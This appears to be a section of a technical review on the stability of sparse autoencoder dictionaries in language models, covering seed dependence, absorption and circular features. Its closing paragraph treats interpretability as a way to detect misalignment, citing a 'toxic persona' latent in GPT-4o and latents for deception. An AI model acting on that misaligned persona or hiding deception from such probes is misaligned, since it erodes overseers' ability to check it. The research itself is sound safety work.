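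Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents are stable units of the model. OpenAI describes a hypothetical dictionary with infinitely many latents and k = 1, which has no reconstruction error but explains nothing. A small example shows how a dictionary could approach that limit. Suppose every activation is a sum of two perpendicular features with positive strengths. Two latents with k = 2 reconstruct it exactly. With k = 1, six latents spread evenly between the two features keep the squared error below 2 per cent of the activation's squared length, and sixty keep it below 0.02 per cent. L0 is half what it was with k = 2, but each latent represents a particular mixture of the two features.

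### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired them across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both matchings.

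The first two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their latents. With seven more dictionaries to compare, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained from different seeds, shared 30 per cent.

Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation got a detection score of 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a single run evidently misses some good latents that another run would find.

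ReLU dictionaries share a much larger fraction of their latents with each other than TopK dictionaries do. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the latents in their ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 small had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at the same sparsity.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 96 TopK dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2. A latent from one dictionary was counted as reappearing in another if that dictionary contained a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the latent's own was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other 95 dictionaries. In the table, which compares several designs with 16,384 latents, a latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95 per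 cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

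TopK is less stable than ReLU, but it reconstructs activations better, and raising k increases both its accuracy and its instability. BatchTopK is no more stable, so the instability doesn't come from forcing every token to use the same number of latents. JumpReLU explains almost as much variance as TopK with about a third as many unstable latents, so the trade-off between accuracy and stability is not strict. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Pythia-160M. On one of its scores for consistency between seeds, TopK falls from 0.84 at k = 32 to 0.70 at k = 128. In another set of dictionaries with an L0 of about 125, ReLU scores 0.83 and TopK 0.67.

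The average of 75 per cent is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and location, half as many latents, and a test that ignored the encoder. The pairing method doesn't explain the gap, since both teams found that one-to-one matching and taking the nearest neighbour gave almost the same results.

Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap between runs falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary has 128 times as many latents as their Llama dictionary, and OpenAI stopped training it before it converged. A second run might therefore share even fewer than 30 per cent of its latents, though this extrapolates across different models and different locations within them.

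### New features, split features and combinations

Larger dictionaries capture information that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting latents from larger ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 small into smaller ones. A latent that lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error adds new information, while one that raises the error adds information the dictionary already covered, which is then counted twice. The latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary predicts the outcome fairly well, with a threshold of about 0.7.

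By this measure, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent dictionary were new compared with a 768-latent dictionary. Adding them all to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. These results support OpenAI's view that small dictionaries are incomplete.

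The other 879 latents mostly represent information that the smaller dictionary already captured, but in a different way. Some result from feature splitting, in which one broad latent becomes several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues had seen a latent for base64 text split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Others resemble combinations of several latents from the smaller dictionary.

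Training for sparsity favours latents that combine features, as in the earlier "French law" example. A small dictionary might have six latents for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each coloured shape. The larger dictionary can represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two, but it has no separate latents for blue and square.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations of this kind by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time,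 compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents.

This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may include something specific to Einstein that the parts leave out. The decomposition also doesn't show whether GPT-2's later layers use the Einstein latent as one unit or several. The largest dictionary in the study had 98,304 latents, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine very large dictionaries.

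### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a clear case of absorption, the problem that Matryoshka dictionaries address, in one of Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. One latent activates on words that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word activates instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction aligns only about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does, but its activation is about five times as high, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

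The researchers then asked Gemma for the word's first letter. Removing the "short" latent affected the answer far more than removing any other latent. After they deleted the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, removing it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had absorbed the general "starts with S" feature, which Gemma's answer depended on.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the general latent stayed off whenever the specific one was on. This lowers the L1 penalty. With both features at strength 1, two separate latents add 2λ, while one latent along their combined direction has a value of √2 and adds 1.41λ for the same reconstruction.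 TopK has no such penalty, but merging the features still frees one of the k latents it can activate. The researchers found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B.

"A is for Absorption" measured how common absorption is by counting words whose first letter a linear probe recognised while the corresponding latents stayed off. A word counted only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The count is probably too low, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakened. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because attention has by then copied the letter to another position.

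Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025) compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and also found that absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. Scores for automated explanations and recovered prediction loss generally improved over the same range, so a developer who checked only those scores would think the larger dictionaries were better overall.

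Absorption and seed dependence seem to be separate problems. Raising k reduces absorption but makes dictionaries from different seeds agree less. Longer training makes them agree more but, according to Paulo and Belrose, increases absorption. A larger dictionary makes both problems worse.

### Circular features

All of this assumes that the model's features are single directions. In the 2024 online discussion of OpenAI's paper, Leo Gao named exceptions to this assumption as one of the main research bottlenecks. He thought sparse autoencoders might not efficiently capture some kinds of information, such as circular features. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would take a year or two to work out this problem and the difficulty of finding circuits.

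Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and others in which a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the activations for weekday names as a cycle. If the seven days were evenly spaced in order around a circle, a dictionary with k = 1 would need seven latents to reconstruct them exactly, one per day. With k = 2, four latents at right angles would be enough, and one that pointed at Monday would also be active on Sunday and Tuesday. Neither dictionary would have a latent for the cycle itself, and a reader could easily miss that Sunday leads back to Monday.

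The four-latent dictionary isn't unique either. Rotating all four directions by 45 degrees keeps the reconstruction perfect, but one latent is then active from Monday to Wednesday. Its cosine with the nearest old latent is 0.71, barely above the usual threshold for a match. The cosine can be lower in more dimensions, since an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.58 with each. Two training runs with different seeds could therefore find the same structure but seem to have learned different latents.

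Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the subspace they spanned in one run closely approximated the corresponding subspace in other runs. They then built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

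This suggests that some disagreement between seeds reflects different choices of coordinates within a region common to every dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the full 768, so knowing the region leaves much about the individual latents undetermined.

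### Whether instability matters

One reply is that unstable latents are less important. In the GPT-2 experiments, they were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The explanations of unstable latents were also more superficial, with the word "substring" appearing in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

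This is reassuring for small dictionaries but less so for very large ones, which are built in large part to capture rare features. The average latent in a dictionary of OpenAI's size fires far less often than the unstable ones in these experiments. We don't know whether instability depends on a latent's absolute frequency or on its frequency relative to other latents in the same dictionary.

Changes to training can make the latents from separate runs agree more. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell early on, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Pooling latents from several runs worked better. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. But pooling requires several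 full training runs, which would take a great deal of compute at OpenAI's scale. The brief training after pooling also made some latents less reproducible again, perhaps because less stable directions help with reconstruction.

Barez and colleagues call a dictionary identifiable if training recovers the true directions and their values, apart from their order and scale. Classical results guarantee this when the true directions overlap little, but the directions in language models probably overlap a lot. A more drastic remedy is to change the language model itself. Barez and colleagues describe work by Miller and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a model together with its autoencoder while forcing the decoder directions to be perpendicular. This makes the latents easier to recover, but it doesn't reveal the units of the original model.

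Agreement between seeds is at least a useful check, because it collapses on a GPT-2 with random weights, where explanation scores can stay high. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritize consistent features, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss. *SAEBench*-style scores cannot replace stability measurements if the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is right that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

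A dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating it as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and picking whichever suits the task. Researchers can still test individual latents directly. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent, for example, showed that its direction affects misalignment, whether or not another seed would have found the same direction. But a missing latent is poor evidence that the model lacks a concept. The model may represent deception even if the dictionary has no latent for it, and a dictionary trained from another seed might have one.
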